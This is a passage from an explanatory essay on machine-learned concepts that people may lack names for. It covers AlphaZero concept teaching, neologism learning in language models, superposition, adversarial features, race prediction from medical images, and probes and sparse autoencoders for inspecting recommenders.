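minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

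Here z_t⁺ is the list of internal numbers at step t of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ is the same for a worse line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small favours directions that use only a few of the network's numbers. (The all-zero vector satisfies the inequalities as written, so a working version also has to exclude it.)

For example, suppose the chosen line produces (2, 1) and then (3, 1), while the worse line produces (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) scores the chosen line higher both times, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where the worse line scores higher, 2 to 1. Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several worse ones that branched off at different points, so fewer directions fit by chance.

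To find advanced ideas, they used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves. They then filtered the candidate ideas twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

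The second filter tested each direction v for novelty by rebuilding it from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games, and again from the main directions in grandmasters' games. It kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the directions left after the first filter. Passing this filter shows that a concept is poorly represented in games people have played, but a grandmaster could still know the idea and seldom get a chance to use it.

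The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each chose moves in puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
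|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times the error. But given how many concepts rose and fell, a standard error calculated in the usual way across all 13 can't be below 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three times the error, which is still real evidence of learning but much less decisive.

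The bigger weakness is that no grandmaster served as a control. Schut and colleagues compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but they didn't show AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles to any grandmaster, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that world champions look for unobvious ideas anyway. They also note that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and call the result a proof of concept.

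The study is also good evidence that people can learn something without being able to name it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into moving a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a slow build-up to an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards, yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common.

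The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because it discarded those that the student network failed to learn, along with those that were already known or applied to only one position. Recommenders would be even harder to study. In chess, researchers can use a very strong program to check whether an unfamiliar idea works. If a recommender groups certain videos together, the only evidence that the grouping works may be that people watched them. There are also no experts who, like chess grandmasters, have a lifetime of training that would help them learn the concept.

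### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also propose a technique, neologism learning, for language models. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by an embedding. The technique adds a new word w, puts it into ordinary requests such as "Give me a w answer", and trains only the embedding e_w:

minimise over e_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a request that contains the new word, y_c is a response that shows the concept, and y_r is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y_c and less likely to produce y_r. Training leaves all the model's other parameters fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

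A researcher teaches a machine a human concept by choosing the responses that fit it, but captures the machine's own concept by having it choose the responses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma, a language model from Google, score its own answers, and trained a word for "good" on the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they then requested extremely good answers in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they requested answers that were extremely not good. Gemma is strongly biased towards giving a 4, which limits what can be concluded from this small difference.

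Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the technique more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, refusals, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples in the training data. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of the gap, reducing the average answer from about 43 sentences to about two.

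Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked the model what its new words meant. It gave "lack" as one synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" instead, the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people see no connection between it and brevity. People already have the concept of a short answer, so only its association with "lack" is foreign to them.

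The most relevant concept tested was "likely", meaning an answer that a stronger model would find more probable than a reference answer. With five examples in the prompt, the smaller model produced such answers 28% of the time, and a trained word raised this to 67%. Part of the word's meaning was probably "short", since 63% of the answers it produced were also short. A person can know the exact definition of "likely" and still be unable to tell which of two answers fits it, so a description of a concept doesn't guarantee that people can make predictions from it.

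Later work has mostly used new words to control models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared them with low-rank adaptation, a common technique that adjusts a model's behaviour with a small set of extra weights. The new words worked better with the same data and training settings, although those settings may not suit both methods equally. When asked to explain a new word, the model sometimes made up more new words, which did little to help a person understand the first. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for a trait that worries the developers, uses that word as the model's entire system prompt in a later step, and removes it before release.

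None of this transfers directly to an ordinary recommender, which doesn't take sentences as input. An auditor could train a new word for a language model on descriptions of videos that score high and low on some feature, then ask the model what the word means. But the answer could cover only what the descriptions contain. If the feature responds to editing rhythm and no description mentions it, the word's meaning won't include it.

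### Long descriptions instead of new words

The opposing view is that people already have all the words they need and only have to combine them. Without the word "house", for example, we could say "a building where people live". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description may exist for any machine concept, but object that it could be too long to use in a sentence or combine with other ideas. That makes new words convenient but not necessary for understanding.

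The later experiments give this view considerable support. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had Gemma answer twelve questions about each new word, then had a stronger model condense the answers into a description. Used in place of the words, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. For five of the seven concepts, the description came within three percentage points of the word or did better.

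Most of the difference comes from one concept, using the word "like" very often, for which the description reached only 32% and the new word reached 103%. That concept is easy to describe in a few words of English, so the poor result reflects how badly the model described its own behaviour and is not evidence of a limit of language.

The experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people lack, because the researchers chose all seven concepts for being ones they could name. A description can also produce the right behaviour without accurately describing the concept. Wrong answers need not be garbled, but the description for them included requests for random strings of characters and incomplete sentences. It still closed 127% of the gap, meaning that the answers it produced scored as more wrong than the training examples.

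The argument from descriptions also needs a limit on length. A complete list of a network's weights and operations describes every concept in it, but nobody can use that list to predict what the network will do with the next video. Whether existing words are enough therefore depends on whether they can form a description short enough for a person to remember and apply. Experimenters can check this with the prediction test.

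### Convergence

The other main objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe this view as an extrapolation from recent progress, in which larger models trained on more data have come to share more human abilities. The related Platonic representation hypothesis is that capable models converge on similar representations because they all learn from the same world. If people's concepts reflect that world too, a good enough model should end up with concepts like ours.

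AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that the structure of a task can lead a network to learn concepts that people also use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or been given these concepts, so the structure of chess must have made them worth learning.

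Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that the gap between human and machine concepts narrows as machines approach human ability and widens again once they pass it. They also expect adversarial examples to persist. These are inputs with tiny changes that alter a model's output for no reason a person can see. AlphaZero fits the first claim reasonably well, because it had learned both familiar concepts and ones that were new to world champions. So convergence can explain much of what a model learns, but auditors still have to worry about the concepts it doesn't explain.

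A concept found in two models may still have no human counterpart. For example, Gemma and Gemini both give short answers when asked for "lack" answers, which no human speaker would do. The two models come from the same company, so their agreement may reflect shared training more than anything about the world.

Recommenders are less likely to converge on human concepts than chess programs or language models are. They learn from users' behaviour on a particular platform, so a feature that helps predict clicks on its homepage may reflect the page's layout more than the items themselves.

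One way to test convergence here is to start from text. Let t_i be a language model's embedding of an item's title, and train a single matrix W on user behaviour so that

q_i = W t_i

serves as the item's vector in a recommender. If the recommendations are good, the language model's embeddings already contain much of the information that predicts taste, and simple weighted sums can extract it. That would count against the idea that behaviour teaches recommenders something wholly foreign to language.

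The resulting features might still have no names. Behaviour determines W, and each entry of q_i can combine thousands of numbers from the language model. Such a sum might stand for cooking, for an unnamed mixture of topics, or for something no person could follow. To find out which, a researcher would still have to show people items that score high and low on that entry and test whether they can predict the next item's score.

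## Why training produces concepts people would not name

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, regardless of whether people could predict when a learned feature is active. This can leave features without obvious names for several reasons. Some of these create a machine-only concept, while others only make a familiar concept hard to find.

### The loss rewards prediction, not description

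Training a recommender mainly minimises its prediction error. The platform can't record a viewer's mood, but someone who has just skipped many videos is probably restless.

| Session | Hour | Device | Skips in the last ten minutes | Video | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23:40 | Phone | 9 | Kneading bread | Yes |
| 2 | 23:55 | Phone | 8 | View from a train | Yes |
| 3 | 00:10 | Phone | 11 | Chess endgame | Yes |
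| 4 | 23:50 | TV | 10 | Kneading bread | No |
| 5 | 13:00 | Phone | 9 | View from a train | No |
| 6 | 23:45 | Phone | 1 | Chess endgame | No |

Genre doesn't help at all, because viewers finished one of the two cooking sessions, one of the two travel sessions and one of the two chess sessions. A late hour, a phone or a restless viewer helps a little, since viewers finished three of the five sessions with each. The combination of all three predicts every session correctly. One unit in a neural network can represent it:

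unit = max(0, late + phone + restless − 2)

Each input is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, so the unit equals 1 in sessions 1 to 3 and 0 in the others. If the pattern held across millions of sessions, training would likely keep this unit.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a simple measure of how much a feature f helps a model to choose between two labels:

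usefulness of f = average of y · f(x)

Here y is +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is +1 for a finished video, the three-way unit has a usefulness of 1, each of its ingredients about 0.45, and each genre 0. Usefulness does not depend on whether anyone has a word for f. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to an image classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

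This cause creates machine-only concepts, though the example is a mild case. People have no word for the concept, but the phrase "restless people on their phones around midnight" describes it well enough to predict every session. A unit that combined several hundred weighted signals would arise in the same way and might have no usable description.

The example also shows how an investigator could mistakenly look for a concept in the content of the videos. The videos that activated this unit show bread, a train and a chess game, and have nothing in common except the circumstances in which people watched them.

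### Superposition

A model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data with known features.

Suppose a model has two dimensions to store three equally important features: cooking, trains and chess. Two directions can be at right angles in a plane, but three can't. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair:

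cooking = (1, 0), trains = (−0.5, 0.87), chess = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model stores a video as the sum of the directions of the video's features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero, a common neural network operation called a ReLU.

| What the video contains | Stored vector | Cooking, trains, chess before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
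|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cooking and trains | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a video has one feature, the model recovers it perfectly. If it has two, the model underestimates both, and if it has all three, the model recovers none of them. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most videos.

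Elhage and colleagues explain why training finds this arrangement by setting the benefit of storing a feature against the interference it causes. For a model without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss is roughly

Σ (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ (w_i · w_j)²

where w_i is the direction of feature i, and the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different features. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs 1 + 0 = 1. The triangle costs 0 + 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the model does better to drop a feature. With the ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is present at a time. The triangle's cost then falls to 0, while dropping a feature still costs 1.

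"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

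This model's three features, cooking, trains and chess, are all familiar, but superposition hides them from an investigator who reads the model's numbers one at a time. The first number rises for cooking and falls for both trains and chess, which suggests a contrast that people don't normally draw.

A rotation can separate features that are at right angles to each other, but not three features in a plane. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder of a given type can still read each feature back to a stated accuracy. The type of decoder matters because, when one dimension stores two very sparse features, a decoder with a ReLU can recover almost all the variation in both, while a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

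How much superposition real recommenders have is less certain. Plain matrix factorisation has no ReLU, so it should behave like the linear model and keep only the most important directions. Neural recommenders do have nonlinear steps like ReLU, and their features are probably sparse, since few videos show trains or chess. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them.

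Superposition can also produce unfamiliar concepts, because it lets a model keep minor features it would otherwise drop, and some of those may have no name. When room is short, a model can instead merge features. Elhage and colleagues found that if features a and b tend to occur together and the model can store only one, it stores their combination, (a + b)/√2, and drops the difference between them. A recommender with too little room might similarly merge "late at night" with "on a phone". No tool could then separate the two by examining the stored vectors, because the model would not have kept the difference.

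### Patterns that people do not perceive

Models sometimes learn useful patterns that people can't see. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many of these examples exploit "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Most researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

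They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and chose a different class, say cat.
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
4. They labelled the changed photograph "cat", although people still saw a dog.
5. They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

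If the tiny changes were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The researchers ran two versions of the experiment on both CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what people can see would have learned to give wrong answers.

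| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the changes must have carried information about the classes, even when everything visible in the images suggested a different class.

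The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test the claim. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that every attempt to replicate the experiments succeeded, including those by two people who had been sceptical at first. Researchers disagreed mostly about how to interpret the results.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled their target classifier 98.6% of the time but fooled a new classifier trained in the same way only 0.8% of the time. Examples made by the standard method fooled the new classifier 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's examples was 2.5% accurate on real photographs, so the examples contained almost nothing useful to learn. The original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples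 come from useful features, only that some do.

This reading now looks right. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result and measured whether each adversarial example also changed the answers of four models that differed only in their random starting values. When they allowed only very small changes to the input, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited faults peculiar to one model. When the changes exceeded a certain size, most attacks exploited patterns that the models shared.

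A harder objection is that non-robust features may be useful for only one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on these features with four methods, three of which don't use labels. They compared each model's accuracy with that of a model trained by the same method on ordinary photographs. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, models trained on non-robust features reached only 31% of the normal accuracy, while those trained on robust features reached 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that don't capture what defines a category such as "cat".

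That may be true, but it gives little reassurance about recommenders. A recommender that predicts whether people will finish a video learns from labels, and these shortcuts work well in that setting. The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from models trained with labels. Other training methods may well find imperceptible patterns of their own.

Another possible explanation doesn't require alien features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attack can slightly activate many features that overlap with its target. Each adds a negligible amount of interference, but together they overwhelm the filter that normally removes it. The altered photograph of a dog would then contain faint traces of many useful features, mixed in a way that looks like noise to people.

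Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and found that more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, by measuring how well another network could reconstruct the classifier's internal numbers. If Gorton and Lewis are right about most cases, many patterns that seem alien are familiar features that are hard to recognize. Their evidence makes superposition a likely contributor to vulnerability to attack, but they don't claim to have shown that it is the only cause.

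The evidence is mixed on whether people can perceive these patterns at all. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report some influence on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement between people and networks dropped to nearly chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which answers participants could choose from. Even if the patterns slightly influence people's guesses, people would still be far from having a concept that they could name or use.

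Imperceptible patterns are therefore the strongest candidates for concepts that people could not learn from examples. However, the evidence comes from image classifiers, so it does not show how many such patterns a video or shopping recommender uses.

### Race in medical images

A pattern that experts can't see may still have a partly ordinary explanation, as an example from medical imaging shows. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible for a person.

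The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also performed well on images from hospitals that supplied none of their training data.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the models were using:

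- **Build and disease.** Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65.
- **Bone density.** Removing the information about bone density hardly mattered, with AUCs for Black patients of 0.96 and 0.945 on two sets of X-rays.
- **Location in the image.** In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough for almost the same performance as the whole.
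- **Visible anatomy.** Performance stayed high after filtering had removed everything that a person would recognise as anatomy.

The researchers could not identify any image feature that explained the result. In their summary, they say that the models did not rely on proxies or on differences in how the images were made. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they allow that several factors together could be partly responsible. They also assumed that, in two of the collections, the way staff took the X-rays was unrelated to a patient's race.

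Later work casts doubt on that presumption. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, contribute substantially to the prediction. It also reports that a model can identify race from a histogram of grey levels, which counts how many pixels have each brightness and ignores where they are. This suggests that the signal comes from overall properties of the image, which can depend on the machine and its settings, rather than from anatomy.

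*RadDiff* (2026) used a system that describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, and trained a model on 5,000 images each from White, Asian and Black patients. It concluded that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race. But a model doesn't necessarily use every difference that can be described between two sets of images. A stronger test would remove the difference and measure how much the model's performance falls.

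Results also vary with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly to other institutions, and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

The models predicted race, which is a familiar concept, but nobody could name the pattern they used to predict it. By 2022, a careful team of more than 20 people had tested the obvious explanations and found none that worked. Part of the pattern now has ordinary names, such as "view position". A failure to name a learned feature may therefore reflect how far an investigation has got more than it reflects the limits of human concepts.

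A model that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* makes this point and describes work by Glocker and colleagues on models trained for diagnosis. After allowing for other differences between patients, they found small but statistically significant differences between racial groups in the models' embeddings.

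### Many models fit equally well

Training data often can't determine which of several features a model should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Suppose the invented viewing log also recorded whether the device was charging, and that it was charging only in sessions 1 to 3. One model might learn the three-way combination of late hour, phone and restlessness, while another might learn only "charging". Both would predict all six sessions correctly, and testing them on more sessions from the same week would not distinguish them if the two patterns still coincided.

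When a restless viewer opens the app at midnight on an unplugged phone, the first model predicts that they will finish the video and the second predicts that they won't. Rotation, by contrast, never changes a prediction.

Nakkiran's experiment measured an example of such hidden differences. The classifiers shared a design and training photographs but differed in their random starting values, and an attack that nearly always fooled one classifier almost never fooled a new one. However, models do not always differ this much. Crawford and colleagues cite several studies in which models with different starting values ended up with very similar boundaries between classes, and the standard attack on Nakkiran's classifiers carried over to another classifier about half the time.

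When a task is underspecified, the concepts a model learns depend on things that the data don't settle, such as the starting values or the design of the network. This doesn't favour nameless concepts over familiar ones. In the example, one of the two models contains a concept with an everyday name and the other doesn't, and their accuracy figures would give the company no reason to prefer either. That an equally accurate model may use familiar concepts is also part of the case for models that people can understand. An auditor who finds an unnamed concept in one version of a recommender therefore can't assume that the task required it, or that the next version will contain it.

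### Learning from behaviour the system helped to cause

Unlike an image classifier, a recommender changes its own future training data, because people can only finish or buy what they come across, and the system determines much of that.

An invented example shows how this could produce a category. A platform happens to show 1,000 new users both a bread video and a train video. Half finish each one, and liking bread is unrelated to liking trains, so about 250 people finish both. The platform shows a second bread video to 1,000 different people, so nobody finishes both bread videos.

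A system that treats videos as similar when the same people finish them will place the first bread video close to the train video and far from the other bread video. It will then recommend the train video to more people who finished the first bread video. If another 400 of them see it and half finish it, the number of people who have finished both rises from 250 to 450, which seems to confirm a connection that began by chance.

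The system could detect the mistake if it took into account which videos it had shown. Among the first 1,000 users, those who finished the bread video were no more likely than those who skipped it to finish the train video. A record of finished videos alone isn't enough to make that comparison.

Researchers usually study these loops by simulation, since a platform can't easily run the same year both with and without its recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) starts from real records of past behaviour. It trains a recommender on them and builds a separate model of what each user would choose unaided. Simulated users then choose items either by their own model or from the recommendations. At regular intervals, the recommender is retrained on data that now include these choices.

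*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) applied periodic retraining of this kind to a simulated online shop. Individual customers came to buy a broader range of items, but they broadened toward similar items. Purchases across all customers became more concentrated on a small set of items with most of the recommenders tested.

The result supports one part of the argument, that a recommender can change the purchase patterns it later learns from. It doesn't show that any recommender formed a new category as a result, because the simulation measured purchases, not the models' internal features. Its customers were also simulated, so the size of the effect depends on how well the choice model represents real shoppers.

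If such categories do form, they are machine-only in an unusual sense, because a person with the platform's display records could easily explain them. The bread video and the train video belong together only because the platform once showed them to the same people. Nothing in either video reveals this, so a person who had only the videos could not work out why the system grouped them.

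## Reading concepts from inside a recommender

Someone who can inspect a recommender's learned numbers can look for concepts in them in two ways. They can choose a concept, such as cooking, and test whether the numbers contain it, or they can use a program to break the numbers into simpler parts and then try to name the parts. Only the second method can find a concept that nobody thought to look for, but its naming step tends to lose concepts that have no name.

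### Looking for a chosen concept

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen human concept from another model's internal numbers. To probe a video recommender for cooking, a researcher labels a few thousand videos as cooking or not, then trains a classifier to predict the label from each video's embedding. If the classifier does well on videos it wasn't trained on, the embeddings contain information about cooking.

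A concept activation vector is the direction such a classifier finds, pointing from the other videos towards the cooking ones. Researchers use it to measure how a model's output changes when an input moves slightly in that direction. This is easy to calculate if the recommender scores by dot product. Suppose the cooking direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and a user's vector is p = (2, 1). Moving a video by a small step ε along v changes its score by

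ε (v · p) = ε (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 2ε

A video that looks slightly more like cooking therefore scores higher for this user. For a user at (1, −2), the change is −ε, so the same video scores lower. The direction also picks up anything that often appears with cooking in the labelled videos, such as close-ups of hands, so how accurately the name "cooking" describes it depends on the examples.

Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, extended this idea from one concept to a long list. They trained a matrix factorisation model on 20 million film ratings and gathered descriptions of the films from IMDB and from a database of plot devices. For each latent factor j, they trained a function f_j to predict a film's value on that factor from its description a_i. Putting these predictions into the usual formula gives what they call a shadow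 model:

r̂_ui ≈ Σ_j p_uj · f_j(a_i)

The shadow model uses named features to predict roughly the same ratings as the original. To explain a rating, Datta and colleagues replace one feature at a time with a random value and record the average change in the prediction. If replacing "science fiction" lowers someone's predicted rating for a *Star Trek* film by half a star on average, the genre has an influence of half a star.

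They tested the explanations on simulated users whose preferences they had set, and scored the match from 0 to 1. With three sets of preferences, the explanations scored 0.75 against the true preferences and 0.51 against partly randomised ones. With ten sets and a larger model, the scores were 0.22 and 0.19, which barely distinguished the true preferences from the partly randomised ones. The recommender may be partly responsible, because the method recovered the preferences perfectly from a model that Datta and colleagues had built by hand to encode them.

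The more basic limit is that f_j can predict a factor only from the listed features. If a factor tracks editing pace and no database records editing pace, f_j has to rely on a correlated feature, such as the action genre, and the explanation will name that genre instead. The only sign of the problem will be that f_j predicts the factor poorly, which doesn't identify the missing feature.

### Political opinion in an embedding

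Politics is a good test for probes because people understand the concept and the recommender never receives it as data. *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems* (2024) reports that some dimensions of a recommender trained on what people shared on Twitter captured their ideological positions. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, repeated the exercise step by step with nearly 40,000 French users. Their recommender, a non-negative matrix factorisation, received only the number of times each person had linked to each of 426,014 websites. It still arranged users from left to right, independently of their age and gender.

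Faverjon and colleagues could read their recommender's numbers because they had trained it themselves. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied a real platform and had to reconstruct the numbers from outside. A browser plug-in recorded 2.5 million "Who to follow" suggestions that X showed to 682 French volunteers. The researchers then searched for 256-dimensional vectors that, under a scoring rule X had published, best reproduced these suggestions and the record of who follows whom. On data they had held back, the reconstruction ranked a suggested account above one that X had not suggested about 70% of the time.

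For each attribute, they looked for the direction in this space that correlated most strongly with it. The correlation was 0.89 for left–right position, 0.86 for hostility to elites, 0.85 for interest in news, 0.73 for popularity, 0.56 for age and 0.38 for gender. A search over 256 dimensions will always find some correlation by chance, but for the 8,249 users whose politics they had estimated, it would be only about 0.18.

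A bigger problem is that both sides of the comparison rely on data about who follows whom. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took users' left–right positions from a dataset that infers them from which politicians people follow, and their reconstruction also relied heavily on follows. Some of the correlation of 0.89 may therefore come from the reconstruction and not from X. X's own system also learns from follows, so it may well contain something similar, but the correlation was measured only in the reconstruction.

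They also tested whether the political direction affects recommendations. They removed it from every user's vector, then kept finding and removing other directions that predicted left–right position until they could detect no significant trace of it. Recommendations from the edited vectors were about half a standard deviation more politically varied, while the topics that the recommended accounts posted about hardly changed.

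The researchers used probes carefully and found the attributes they had chosen to look for. Each attribute accounts for at most a few directions, so most of the 256-dimensional space remains undescribed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses embeddings through many units of which few are active at once, in the hope that each unit has one meaning. Researchers hope that it will undo superposition. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which uses one to study why recommenders favour popular items, gives the standard form:

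a = ReLU(W_encᵀ (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec a + b

Here x is the embedding, a lists the activations of the units, x̂ is the reconstructed embedding, and training sets the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of the embedding with a direction for each unit, and sets negative results to zero.
2. A sparsity rule keeps most units inactive.
3. The decoder multiplies each active unit's own direction by its activation and adds up the results.
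4. Training compares this sum with the original embedding and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference, ‖x − x̂‖².

The earlier example of superposition stored three topics in two dimensions, with cooking at (1, 0), trains at (−0.5, 0.87) and chess at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has learned three units with these directions. A cooking video then produces the activations (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). The embedding's first number mixes all three topics, but each unit responds to one. A video with both cooking and trains, stored at (0.5, 0.87), produces (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the original, so the missing half is reconstruction error.

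Without a sparsity rule, the autoencoder could copy every embedding by using many units at once, and none would need a clear meaning. One common rule adds the sum of the activations to the training loss. Another, called top-K, keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A third sets a target ρ for each unit's average activation p_j and penalises departures from it:

ρ log(ρ / p_j) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − p_j))

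If the target is 0.05, the penalty is zero for a unit that averages 0.05 and about 0.49 for one that averages 0.5.

### Preserving the recommendations

Sparse autoencoders became popular as a tool for language models. Recommenders differ because an item's embedding matters only through the scores it produces with users' embeddings. A reconstruction close to the original embedding can still change those scores.

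Take the earlier user at (2, 1) and film A at (1, 2), whose score is 4. Reconstructing the film as (1.2, 1.6) or as (1.4, 2.2) gives the same squared error, 0.2. But the first reconstruction still scores 4 for this user, and the second scores 5. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a loss for errors in the predictions:

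L_pred = average of (ŷ_ui − ỹ_ui)²

The average runs over a random sample of users and items, ŷ_ui is the recommender's original score, and ỹ_ui is its score for the reconstructed embeddings. Arviv and colleagues freeze the recommender and pass the error back through it to adjust only the autoencoder. Without this loss, the top 30 recommendations from reconstructed embeddings matched the originals poorly. Increasing the loss's weight improved the match, but too much made the units less coherent.

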